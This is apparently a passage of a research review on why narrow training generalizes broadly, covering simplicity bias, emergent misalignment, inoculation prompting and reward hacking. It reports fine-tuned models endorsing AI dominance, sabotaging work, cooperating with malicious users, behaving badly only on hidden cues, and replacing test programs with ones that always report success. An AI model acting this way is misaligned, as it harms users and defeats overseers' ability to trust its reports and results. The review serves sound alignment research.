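In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested whether a network would use every reliable feature it had. They defined a feature's complexity as the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to classify as accurately as that feature allows. A feature needs one piece if its positive values all belong to one class and its negative values to the other, and four if the classes alternate in five bands along a line.

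One of Shah and colleagues' datasets had 50 features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. One was linear and the other 49 had five bands. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which broke its link with the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 others made no difference. Yet when they removed the linear feature and trained on the same number of examples, the networks learned the five-band features and classified perfectly.

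Another version of the test used pictures that showed a handwritten digit above a vehicle. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks learned to classify the pictures using only the digit, although a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

Shah and colleagues also provide the clearest case of networks relying on a less predictive feature when a more predictive one was available. They added noise to the linear feature so that it predicted only 95% of the labels, and combined it with seven-band features that predicted all of them. The networks still used only the linear feature. Their accuracy on new data was about 95%, and it fell to 50% when the researchers shuffled that feature. The networks got 98 to almost 100% of the training data right, so they must have memorized many of the exceptions instead of learning a rule that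 covered every example.

Frequency cannot explain these results, because every feature was present in every example. If finishing the task is the easier regularity to learn, a model could therefore learn it instead of a rule that is equally common in training. But these networks were small and started from random parameters, and pretraining can change which features are easy to learn, as Lim and colleagues found with cats and dogs.

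### Does "available" just mean "learned"?

Availability cannot explain why networks use texture if the only evidence that texture is available is that networks use it. The same objection applies to the claim that outcome-seeking generalizes because success is more salient than rules. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier work lacked a general, rigorous definition of a feature. Researchers therefore relied on partly artificial datasets, where they could build in the features themselves.

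Whether a measure escapes the objection depends on when researchers fix it:

| Measure | Used by | When it is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification, or layers to undo | Hermann and colleagues | Before training |
| Number of straight pieces in the boundary | Shah and colleagues | Before training |
| Strength in the network's starting state | Pezeshki and colleagues | Before training |
| Overuse of the background in photos | Hermann and colleagues | After training |
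| Fit between the kernel and a shortcut labeling | Lim and colleagues | Labeling chosen after training |

Hermann and colleagues object that Pezeshki and colleagues' measure of strength doesn't separate availability from predictivity. Their own first evidence that the background in Waterbirds was highly available was circular, because they inferred its availability from how much the networks used it. They then tested the inference by making the background smaller or colorless before training, and the networks relied on it less.

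Lim and colleagues' measure is harder to defend, because they chose the shortcut labelings by inspecting a trained network's predictions. The measure also partly reflects frequency, since larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, and it can miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present. They avoided the first problem on images where they planted the shortcut themselves, as a patch in the corner. The measured availability rose as they enlarged the patch.

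For language models, the most useful measure of how easily a feature can be extracted comes from Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They train a classifier to detect a feature from a model's internal representations and count the bits needed to transmit the correct labels with the classifier's help. The fewer bits needed, the easier the feature is to extract. A label takes one bit when the classifier is guessing between two options and about 0.015 bits when it gives the right answer a 99% probability. Suppose two classifiers, each detecting a different feature, have 20,000 labels each, and one goes from guessing to 99% after 100 examples while the other does so after 10,000. The totals are about 390 and 10,100 bits, even though both classifiers end up equally accurate.

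Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, used description length to predict what a network would learn in a separate training run. They trained a small network on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. A target feature determined each sequence's label, and the presence of the number 2 was a misleading feature. In the basic dataset, half the sequences contained both features and half contained neither. For other runs, they replaced some sequences with ones that contained the 2 but not the target feature.

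When the target was the presence of the number 1, its description took 290 bits, and replacing 0.1% of the sequences was enough to remove the errors. When the target was that the first and last numbers matched, its description took about 398,000 bits, and the network kept making errors even when many sequences contradicted the misleading feature. In tests on pretrained language models, including BERT and GPT-2, description length also helped predict which grammatical features the models would use.

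Researchers can answer the circularity objection by measuring how easy each feature is before the fine-tuning run they want to predict, because their prediction can then turn out to be wrong. This works only for features they can name in advance, so it won't reveal a shortcut nobody has thought of.

### Finishing the task and keeping the rule

Finishing the task may be the easier goal because its signs are usually plain. The prompt contains the task, and a message that the tests passed appears directly in the model's context. To recognize a misleading report, the model has to compare what it wrote with the information it has, which is more like checking whether two distant numbers match than spotting a 1. Starvation could add to the difference. If most successful attempts are also honest, pursuing success already earns nearly all the reward, so little training signal is left for learning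 honesty.

Some rules, however, are much easier to learn than the tasks they govern. A ban on editing a certain file depends on little more than the file's name, and the model trained by Liu, Dong and colleagues learned a length limit more easily than hard mathematics. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that short training on mathematics mainly strengthened internal features for paragraph breaks, new lines and the boundaries between reasoning steps. Accuracy rose sharply when the grader required a particular answer format, but only modestly when it did not. A rule about presentation was the easiest to learn, but it didn't compete with the outcome, because following it was part of earning the reward.

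How easy a regularity is to follow also differs from how easy it is to represent as a goal. A model may find a theorem extremely hard to prove and still recognize at once that a correct proof will be rewarded. It may also learn to keep answers short without acquiring a general tendency to obey limits. Pretraining complicates the comparison further, since a model that has read a lot about honest people may already represent honesty as one broad trait.

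None of these experiments compares the availability of the two goals. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) come closest in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, because they used reinforcement learning and measured description length beforehand. They rewarded GPT-2 for writing positive text when a prompt contained a target feature and negative text when it didn't. In one task, the target was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the misleading feature was the word "review" before the rating.

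When the two features always occurred together in training, the easier the target was to extract relative to the misleading feature, the more likely the model was to learn it. The model learned the easiest targets without seeing any examples of the misleading feature alone. For three harder targets, it stopped being misled only when such examples made up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training prompts. Even 50% may not have been enough to teach the target in that task, because the model seems to have learned to write negative text whatever the prompt, which is the right response to the misleading feature alone but not to the target.

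Cruz and colleagues tested one pair of features at a time, in models far smaller than current ones, and left out runs in which training failed. Their features were also properties of a prompt, whereas finishing a task and keeping a rule concern the results of the model's actions. To compare these goals, researchers could measure how easily a pretrained model can tell which actions would finish a task and which would break a rule. They could then train it with both signals equally common and test it where the goals conflict. But a short description length would show only that the model can easily recognize a violation, and it might still commit one.

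## Why narrow training data can teach a broad lesson

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and some of those answers endorsed AI dominance. Broad bad behavior that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples is called emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same effect from training on wrong answers about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and several other subjects, with 6,000 requests in each subject. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

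The effect is a useful test because frequency in the fine-tuning data can't explain it. Every example of bad medical advice fits both the lesson "give harmful medical advice" and the lesson "give harmful answers". Because the data contain only medical questions, the two lessons have the same count, share and breadth, so something else must determine which one the model learns.

### Forcing the lesson to stay narrow

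Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, tried to teach a model only the narrow lesson. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, their model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Adding good advice on other subjects did not remove the general misalignment while preserving the bad medical advice. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. At a ratio of 1 to 12, the broad misalignment disappeared, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

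A direct penalty on change worked. The researchers took questions on other subjects and measured how far the fine-tuned model's probabilities for each next word had moved from the original model's, a distance called the KL divergence. They then minimized

loss = error on the bad medical advice + *β* × KL divergence on other subjects

With a large *β*, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a smaller *β*, some models seemed to have learned only to give bad medical advice. They became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the changes from fine-tuning, so they had learned the general lesson too, but too weakly for it to show.

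The number of distinct examples mattered too. Repeated training on very few examples (about four for the smallest set of trainable parameters, 15 to 25 for a larger one) could also produce a narrowly misaligned model, though that model gave bad medical advice much less often. Every run used only medical examples, so more distinct examples could broaden the lesson without widening the range of subjects.

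### Smaller and sturdier changes

Soligo and colleagues then compared a narrow and a general solution to the same training task. They did this for three small additions to a frozen model: a single vector added to its internal signals, and two sizes of adapter (a compact set of extra weights).

The researchers measured efficiency by scaling each solution to different sizes and recording its error on the medical training data. The general solution reached a lower error with a smaller change to the model. To measure stability, they mixed random noise into each solution, and the narrow one's error rose faster at every noise level. When they removed the penalty from models that had learned the narrow solution and continued training, the models went back to the general solution.

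A calculation with two weights shows why gradient descent would prefer the general solution. Suppose the model will give bad medical advice once the score for such advice has risen by 10. Weight *u* strengthens a trait that the model already represents clearly, harmfulness in general, and weight *v* acts only when the subject is medicine. The clear representation makes *u* three times as effective:

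rise on medical questions = 3*u* + *v*

rise on other questions = 3*u*

Gradient descent pushes each weight in proportion to its effect, so *u* grows three times as fast as *v*. Training reaches the target at *u* = 3 and *v* = 1. If a penalty holds *u* at zero, *v* has to do all the work:

| Solution | *u* | *v* | Rise on medical questions | Rise on other questions | Size of the change | Medical rise after noise |
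|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without penalty | 3 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 3.2 | 9.8 |
| With penalty | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.8 or 15.8 |

Both solutions fit the medical data equally well, but the narrow one needs a change about three times as large. The last column shows what happens when a fifth of each solution is replaced with noise at right angles to it, following the mixing rule of Soligo and colleagues. The noise barely affects the first solution, but it makes the narrow one overshoot or fall far short, depending on the noise's direction. Once the penalty is removed, any remaining error again pushes *u* three times as hard as *v*.

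If *u* is *a* times as effective as *v*, the fraction of the rise that carries over to other subjects is *a*²/(*a*² + 1). This fraction is 90% when *a* = 3 and 50% when the two weights are equally effective. So some spread happens by default, and a broad trait can account for most of the change even if it is only slightly easier to reach than a narrow one.

The calculation doesn't explain why the general solution in the real model had a lower error even when each solution was scaled to its best size. The narrow solution may sometimes fail to recognize a medical question, although a modern language model should have little trouble doing so. Even rare failures could matter, because a few large mistakes can raise the average cross-entropy considerably. A model that gives the required answer a probability of 90% on 98% of examples, and 1% on the rest, has an average error of 0.195. A model that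 gives it 85% every time has a lower error, 0.163. The data may also have favored a broad trait from the start. GPT-4o had written the bad advice under a short instruction to be subtly misaligned, and a general character may reproduce such text better than a conditional rule does.

Other attempts to find a narrow solution gave similar results. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice and varied how the learning rate changed during training. No schedule clearly reduced misalignment without raising training error. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that restrains selected internal features during fine-tuning. The method limited misalignment for one pass through the data, but misalignment returned when training continued.

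### Topics and tasks

The lesson a model learns from narrow data spreads less evenly than the word "general" suggests. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated the topic of a request from its task in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They combined three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization) and generated 4,100 harmful examples for each of the 12 combinations. A harmful summary, for instance, leaves out the warnings in the original passage. They fine-tuned a model on each combination separately and tested each resulting model on all 12.

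Misalignment spread readily to other topics when the task stayed the same, and less readily to other tasks. But it transferred strongly between advice and tutoring, possibly because both can involve telling the user what to do. The wording of a question also mattered, because open-ended questions leave more room for harmful answers that still make sense.

Askin and colleagues repeated the test in an artificial language, where they controlled everything that a small model learned. Each task had two valid answers, such as the last item in a sequence or the first. They first trained the model to give one kind of answer, labeled "aligned", for every task and topic. They then fine-tuned it on the other kind for ten steps of 16 examples, using one task and one topic. On that task, the second kind of answer became 84 to 93 percentage points more common across all five topics, including one that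 shared almost nothing with the fine-tuning topic. On the other five tasks, the increase ranged from almost nothing to 78 points.

Misalignment also spread further across topics on tasks that the aligned model had learned well. This may be partly because poorly learned tasks are harder to misalign, but the trend remained, though weaker, when the researchers measured spread relative to the effect on the training topic. They suggest that a well-learned task uses the same internal computation on every topic, so changing that computation affects them all. This evidence is suggestive at best because it comes from only six tasks.

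If constraints spread in the same way, the breadth of training data should be measured more by the kinds of task it covers than by its subjects. For example, honesty training on progress reports about code might carry over to progress reports about accounting but have less effect on how the model gives advice.

Repair depended less on the task. When Askin and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned model on good answers from almost any of the 12 combinations, misalignment fell to nearly zero on a test covering 29 subjects, whichever combination had caused it. Narrow examples of good conduct can therefore have broad effects too, which is a problem for the claim that constraints stay local. But these models had already had extensive safety training, so the good examples may have revived a disposition instead of creating one.

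The speed of such repairs is also in doubt. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first found that 40 examples of safe financial advice realigned Qwen2.5-14B, which then resisted a second round of bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again. Askin and colleagues used 4,100 examples for each repair, so their result doesn't depend on repair being that fast.

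*Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) compares two ways to repair training data that mixes bad medical advice with ordinary chat. Deleting a quarter of the bad examples had little measurable effect on misalignment. Replacing that quarter with corrected answers to the same questions, which contradict the bad lesson, cut misalignment by about a third.

### Easy now because it was frequent before

A defender of frequency can accept all of this and argue that frequency in pretraining explains the result. Harmfulness may be easy to strengthen because the pretraining data contains so much about villains and swindlers. The threefold advantage of the weight *u* in the calculation would then come from that earlier frequency. Soligo and colleagues report such a link, finding that the general solution is more influential than the narrow one on the pretraining distribution.

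The artificial language allowed Askin and colleagues to vary pretraining itself. They pretrained four models in which the "misaligned" kind of answer made up between 32.5% and 100% of the examples. They then gave all four the same alignment training and a brief narrow fine-tuning on one combination. The table shows how often the "misaligned" answer then appeared in the other combinations:

| Task used for narrow fine-tuning | 32.5% misaligned pretraining | 100% misaligned pretraining |
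|---|---|---|
| Hardest task | about 7% | about 15% |
| Easiest task | 15–18% | 15–18% |

For the hardest task, the spread also grew relative to the effect on the trained combination, from 20% of it to 37%. Earlier frequency therefore seems to widen the spread when a task is hard to learn, but to make little difference when the task is easy. However, the researchers measured how often the final model gave the "misaligned" answer, not how much that rate had risen since alignment training, so some of the difference may predate the narrow fine-tuning. The labels were also arbitrary, since naming the first item in a sequence does not resemble malice.

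Evidence from real text shows how frequency could make a trait easy to reach. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studies factual relations, such as those between countries and their capitals. A model represents this relation linearly when one simple transformation maps any country to its capital, which makes the relation easy to extract and manipulate. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, a linear representation consistently formed once the paired names had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for a smaller OLMo model. In the OLMo models, it didn't matter when in pretraining the pairs appeared. This finding is a correlation, and it concerns facts, not traits such as harmfulness.

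In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked directly for the source of the trait. They identified internal features that grow stronger during harmful fine-tuning, and found that amplifying a single feature could make up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. The stories may have given the model the concept, but fine-tuning reliably made the model act on it only when the examples were written as an assistant's answers.

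The pretraining experiments of Tice and colleagues give the reply some support. When they filtered out most of the text about AI, the rate of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 31%. Adding documents about AIs behaving badly had a narrower effect, since the rate stayed at 40% on questions about scenarios those documents did not cover. What a model reads often in pretraining can therefore shape its dispositions, but these rates measure its choices straight after pretraining, not how far a later narrow lesson spreads.

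The reply supports frequency as an explanation but does little to support the frequency-gap argument, which counts signals in reinforcement learning. If pretraining counts too, honesty and dishonesty have both been common since that first stage, where outcome rewards do not occur. A company could then know exactly how often it rewards success and how often it penalizes lying, and still be unable to predict which lesson will generalize.

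### Task first, spread later

In the largest study of the effect, the general lesson often showed up last, though it might be expected to show up first if it is the easier one. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models, ranging from 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code, and trained copies on secure code for comparison. They then asked the models to complete 240 neutral sentences, including one that began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

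Only two of the 12 models were significantly more misaligned than their secure copies in both training runs, and three more were in one run. The researchers saved versions of each model at intervals. On average, the last version with no significant misalignment had already learned 93% of the coding task. GPT-4o also became misaligned, though its intermediate versions are not available. Training it at 3% of the default learning rate preserved 97.7% of the task skill and removed about three-quarters of the misalignment.

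Reckless medical advice gave a very different result:

| | Insecure code | Reckless medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Open models that became misaligned | 2 of 12 in both runs, 3 in one run | 12 of 12 |
| Average progress when misalignment appeared | 93% | 39% |
| Avoidable while keeping 90% of the task skill | in 5 of 7 affected runs | never |

Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the contrast to subject matter, since reckless medical advice concerns safety and harm, and their test includes questions about both. Truthfulness is further from the training task, and in the medical models it usually declined later or not at all.

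Misalignment can appear late in training even if the model learns a general lesson from the beginning. Suppose 90% of the rise in score carries over to other subjects, as in the calculation with *u* and *v*. The score for insecure code starts at −3. The score for a violent reply to an everyday question starts at −8, because safety training has made such replies very unlikely. After the code score rises by 6, the model writes insecure code 95% of the time and gives a violent reply 7% of the time. After a rise of 10, it does so over 99% and 73% of the time, respectively. The same change produces both behaviors, but the model seems to have finished learning the task before the misalignment becomes obvious. This account fits the weakly penalized models of Soligo and colleagues, which seemed narrow until the researchers scaled up the change.

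Schreiber and Goldstein counted a version as safe when its difference from the copy trained on secure code was not statistically significant, so stopping early may still leave a small general change in place. Adversarial prompts could bring back some of the misalignment, though at rates comparable to those of the secure-code models.

### How broad is the effect?

Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, and in the insecure-code experiments the only models affected in both runs had more than 200 billion parameters. But there were only two such models, and other researchers have produced the effect in much smaller models by training them on bad advice.

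Li, Dai and colleagues argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization and weakens with distance from the training data. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal representation of each of 822 test prompts lay from the average representation of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that distance predicted the order perfectly. The researchers did not find this pattern consistently when they instructed a model to act evil, so fine-tuning doesn't simply switch on an evil character.

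The format of the data mattered too. Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. This cut misalignment by 52.5% on average.

They also dispute that a model has one general direction for misalignment. Soligo and colleagues had found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets arrive at the same one. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated), but the directions from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%.

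Mixing in harmless data can also suppress the effect. *Activation Oracles*, a 2025 paper on reading models' internal signals, describes six models trained on half bad advice and half ordinary chat, and reports significant misalignment in only one. Soligo and colleagues' model, however, became misaligned when trained on five parts good advice to one part bad. The studies used different models and different harmless data, so the share of bad examples alone doesn't predict the outcome.

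The two sides disagree more about how far the lesson reaches than about how easy it is to learn. The weight *u* from the earlier calculation is large in conversations that resemble the training data and small in distant ones. The effect still extends far beyond medical advice, which shows that a disposition can spread well beyond the contexts in which the model learned it.

### From bad advice to outcome rewards

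Emergent misalignment is evidence against any version of the frequency-gap argument that requires a regularity to appear in many contexts before it becomes general. One context can be enough if the broad lesson is easier to learn than the narrow one. Both sides can use this point, since a rule trained on a few kinds of task might spread widely, and so might a drive to succeed learned only from coding problems.

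We can't tell from this case which of the two is easier. These experiments mostly used supervised fine-tuning, in which the training data specify every word of the bad answer. Reinforcement learning can also lead to broad misalignment when it rewards hacking, but most outcome rewards go to honest solutions. Bad advice is also very unlike what a safety-trained model would otherwise write, so training on it pushes the model hard toward a different character. A conscientious programmer and a ruthless one would both write a correct solution to a coding problem, so rewarding it does not obviously strengthen one character over the other.

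The method of Soligo and colleagues could help test whether outcome-seeking spreads more readily than honesty. Researchers could train a model to put success ahead of the rules in one domain, with and without a penalty for changing its behavior in other domains, and compare the sizes of the two solutions. They could then do the same for honesty. If narrow outcome-seeking needed a much larger change to the model than general outcome-seeking, while narrow and general honesty needed changes of similar size, outcome-seeking would be more likely to spread than honesty, even with equal numbers of examples.

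## Whether the context already predicts the signal

Context can outweigh frequency in two ways. If something in the context already predicts a reward, repeating the reward adds almost nothing to what the model learns. And if a cue marks when a regularity applies, the model can learn to follow the regularity only when that cue is present.

### Prediction error and blocking

Psychologists worked out the arithmetic of expected rewards by studying animals. In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for how an animal comes to associate a cue, such as a tone, with a reward, such as food. On each trial, the strength *V* of a cue that is present changes by

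Δ*V* = *αβ*(*λ* − Σ*V*)

Here *α* is the cue's salience and *β* is a learning rate that depends on the reward. *λ* is the most strength the reward can support, so a larger reward has a larger *λ*. Σ*V* is the combined strength of all the cues present, which represents how much reward the animal already expects. The difference in the brackets is the prediction error.

Suppose *αβ* is 0.3 and *λ* is 1. A tone comes before food 20 times. The first trial raises the tone's strength by 0.3, the second raises it by 0.21, and after the twentieth it is 0.999. A light then comes on together with the tone, and food follows another 20 times. The prediction error is now less than 0.001, so the light gains almost nothing, and further trials would not help. This effect is called blocking, and Leon Kamin had demonstrated it in rats a few years earlier. The table compares it with other kinds of training:

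| Training | Times food followed the light | Final strength of tone | Final strength of light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone with food 20 times, then tone and light with food 20 times | 20 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tone and light with food 20 times | 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tone with food 20 times, then tone and light with double the food 20 times | 20 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Tone and light with food 100 times, alternating with light and no food 100 times | 100 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

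The light comes before food most often in the last row, yet it ends up with no strength because the tone better predicts when food will arrive. Doubling the food restores learning because the extra food is unexpected. Salience matters when cues compete from the start. If the tone were four times as salient as the light in the second row, the tone's final strength would be 0.8 and the light's would be 0.2.

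The same formula describes gradient descent on squared error in a linear network whose inputs are the cues. Blocking resembles gradient starvation, except that one cue has a head start from earlier training. Language models learn in stages, so such head starts are common. Suppose a model already gives honest answers in customer-service chats because it imitates a polite employee. Training it on thousands more of these chats would produce little error from which it could learn a wider rule about honesty.

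### Surprising words spread further

In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) measured how surprise affects what a language model learns from a single text. They used 1,320 short texts, each containing one of 12 keywords, such as "vermilion", "Tajikistan" or "electrician". The texts ranged from plain facts to scrambled words. One described hurricanes as popular gathering places and ended by linking joy with the color vermilion.

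The researchers trained a model on one text at a time, inserting it into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of otherwise ordinary training data. They then gave the model unrelated prompts on the same theme. After the hurricane text, a model wrote that polluted water could be vermilion. For each text, they calculated

leakage = average of (keyword's probability after training / its probability before)

over the unrelated prompts. The best predictor of leakage was how probable the model had found the keyword in its text before training. It predicted leakage better than the text's length or the model's overall error on the text. Keywords with a probability below about one in a thousand leaked into other answers, while more probable ones hardly did. The pattern held in two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 and in the open models Gemma and Llama. Each keyword appeared in 110 texts, so the researchers could compare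 texts with the same keyword, which rules out the explanation that rare words simply leak more.

Many presentations were not necessary. When a text appeared in only one batch in 20, the pattern was already clear after three presentations.

To test whether surprise causes the leakage, Sun and colleagues rewrote 48 of the leakiest texts, adding intermediate steps that made the keyword more predictable. Leakage fell by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, although the models still learned the texts. Rewriting alone doesn't explain the drop, because ordinary paraphrases reduced leakage less.

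It is unclear why surprise has this effect. With cross-entropy loss, a keyword with probability *p* gets a push of 1 − *p*. This is 0.999 for a probability of one in a thousand and 0.9 for one in ten, so a single step differs little between the two. But to reach a probability of 90%, the keyword's score must rise by about 9.1 in the first case and only 4.4 in the second. This difference could explain a gradual trend but not a threshold. It also implies that leakage should grow as the model memorizes the text, which the researchers observed in PaLM 2 but not in Gemma or Llama.

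A model can even retain a text while spreading its content much less. When Sun and colleagues discarded the largest 8% of the parameter changes, PaLM 2 retained the texts, but leakage fell by a median of 96%.

A stray word is much narrower than a general disposition, and the leakage was much weaker when the prompt was on a different theme, such as countries instead of colors. Still, the experiment shows that a few surprising examples can affect answers to prompts very unlike the training text. If rules behave similarly, an example that corrects what the model would otherwise do could affect more of its behavior than many examples of what it already does.

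### Asking for the bad behavior

If surprise makes a behavior spread, a developer could contain an unwanted behavior by making it expected. In inoculation prompting, developers do this by adding an instruction that asks for the unwanted behavior to the training examples, then leaving the instruction out when people use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then did both in ordinary conversation. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, the model answered ordinary questions in English but still often used capitals. Asking for capitals instead had the opposite effect.

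Suppose a model would start an answer in Spanish with probability 0.001 without the instruction and 0.99 with it. The push toward Spanish is then 0.999 without the instruction and 0.01 with it, about a hundred times smaller. It is smaller because the instruction already predicts the Spanish, much as the tone already predicted the food.

In another of their experiments, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, and the fine-tuned model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When the researchers added the Spanish instruction to the Spanish half only, the model reliably answered in French. Spanish was equally frequent in both datasets, so frequency alone can't explain why it became a general habit with only one of them.

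The method also works on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three narrow datasets that normally cause it, including insecure code. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, although the models still learned the narrow behavior.

Irrelevant instructions did not prevent misalignment, nor did a similar-looking one that left out the bad behavior. This suggests that an instruction has to make the behavior less surprising, not just mark the training examples as a special case. In a further test, Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B that a character named Bob speaks Spanish. After that, "You are Bob" worked about as well as a direct request for Spanish. A matching instruction about Alice, who writes in capitals, had a weaker effect.

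Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method in four other settings in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. In one, they fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on solutions that passed a visible test by hard-coding its answer. When the training prompts asked for code that worked only on that test, the model hacked less afterwards and wrote more correct solutions. The other three settings involved flattery of users who were wrong, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

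Wichers and colleagues also measured how strongly each instruction brought out the bad behavior before training. The stronger this effect, the better the instruction usually worked as an inoculation, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four comparisons. Qwen2-7B was an exception, because several instructions protected it well even though none made it hack before training. So surprise can't be the whole explanation, at least as measured by the model's behavior before training. They also saw preliminary signs that the protection weakens with longer training.

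### Behavior that waits for a cue

An inoculated model may still have learned the behavior and tied it to a cue. *Conditional misalignment*, by Jan Dubiński and colleagues, describes several such cases. In one, GPT-4.1 was trained on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When asked its name in the format of those 90 answers, it claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training nearly eliminated this in most runs. But when the researchers tested the model with that instruction, the rate rose to almost 100%. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, could bring out the persona.

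Such a cue can form without an added instruction. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The fine-tuned model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, including one from a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The model had learned to give bad advice beyond recipes, though not in every context.

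Later training can also leave a conditional behavior behind. The researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good chat. Misalignment almost vanished from answers to ordinary questions, but it was about ten times as common when the prompt asked for answers in a code format. That rate was still 0.4%, so the chat training had also greatly weakened the conditional behavior.

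Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt in the training context. When they tested it with the same prompt, it gave misaligned answers to other questions about 12% of the time if it had trained on its own wrong answers, and about 22% if it had trained on another model's. In two other models, conditional misalignment was higher when the model assigned lower probability to the training answers.

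*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the inoculation phrase as an accidental trigger and tests a remedy, which is to collect the inoculated model's answers without the phrase and then train the model to give the same answers when the phrase is present.

### Reward hacking in chat and agentic work

The experiments on inoculation and cues used supervised fine-tuning. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic instead studied reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's real training. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, by Joey Yudelson and Vladimir Ivanov, MacDiarmid's team first gave the model documents about possible hacks. After the model learned to hack, it also sabotaged work and cooperated with malicious users.

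Anthropic tried to repair this model with ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts. Dubiński and colleagues report that this removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, where the model carries out tasks instead of just answering questions. Yudelson and Ivanov report that more diverse safety training worked.

Inoculation also worked. Dubiński and colleagues report that telling the model during reinforcement learning that hacking was acceptable cut the broader misalignment by 75 to 90% on tests that did not include that instruction. Adding the permission to finished attempts and then fine-tuning on them was less effective, and misalignment remained, especially on agentic tests.

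Yudelson and Ivanov got a very different result using reinforcement learning alone. They trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on a varied set of hackable coding tasks, without documents describing the hacks. Both models learned to hack, and in some attempts they replaced the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. But they showed almost no broader misalignment, either on the questions used to detect emergent misalignment or on the six tests from the Anthropic study.

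Supervised fine-tuning on bad examples made both models broadly misaligned, so they were capable of it. Surprise could explain part of the difference. As in the number game of Khalifa and colleagues, reinforcement learning can reward a hack only if the model already tries it sometimes, whereas supervised fine-tuning can use examples the model would almost never write. But this can't explain why Anthropic's model became misaligned, since that model also learned from its own attempts.

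The documents about hacks might have encouraged Anthropic's model to see hacking as part of a bad character. But the documents weren't essential, because the researchers also found misalignment when they described the hacks in the prompt instead. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models and got consistent hacking but inconsistent misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge that their training may have been too weak. Their tests could also have missed misalignment that appears only with particular cues from the training tasks.

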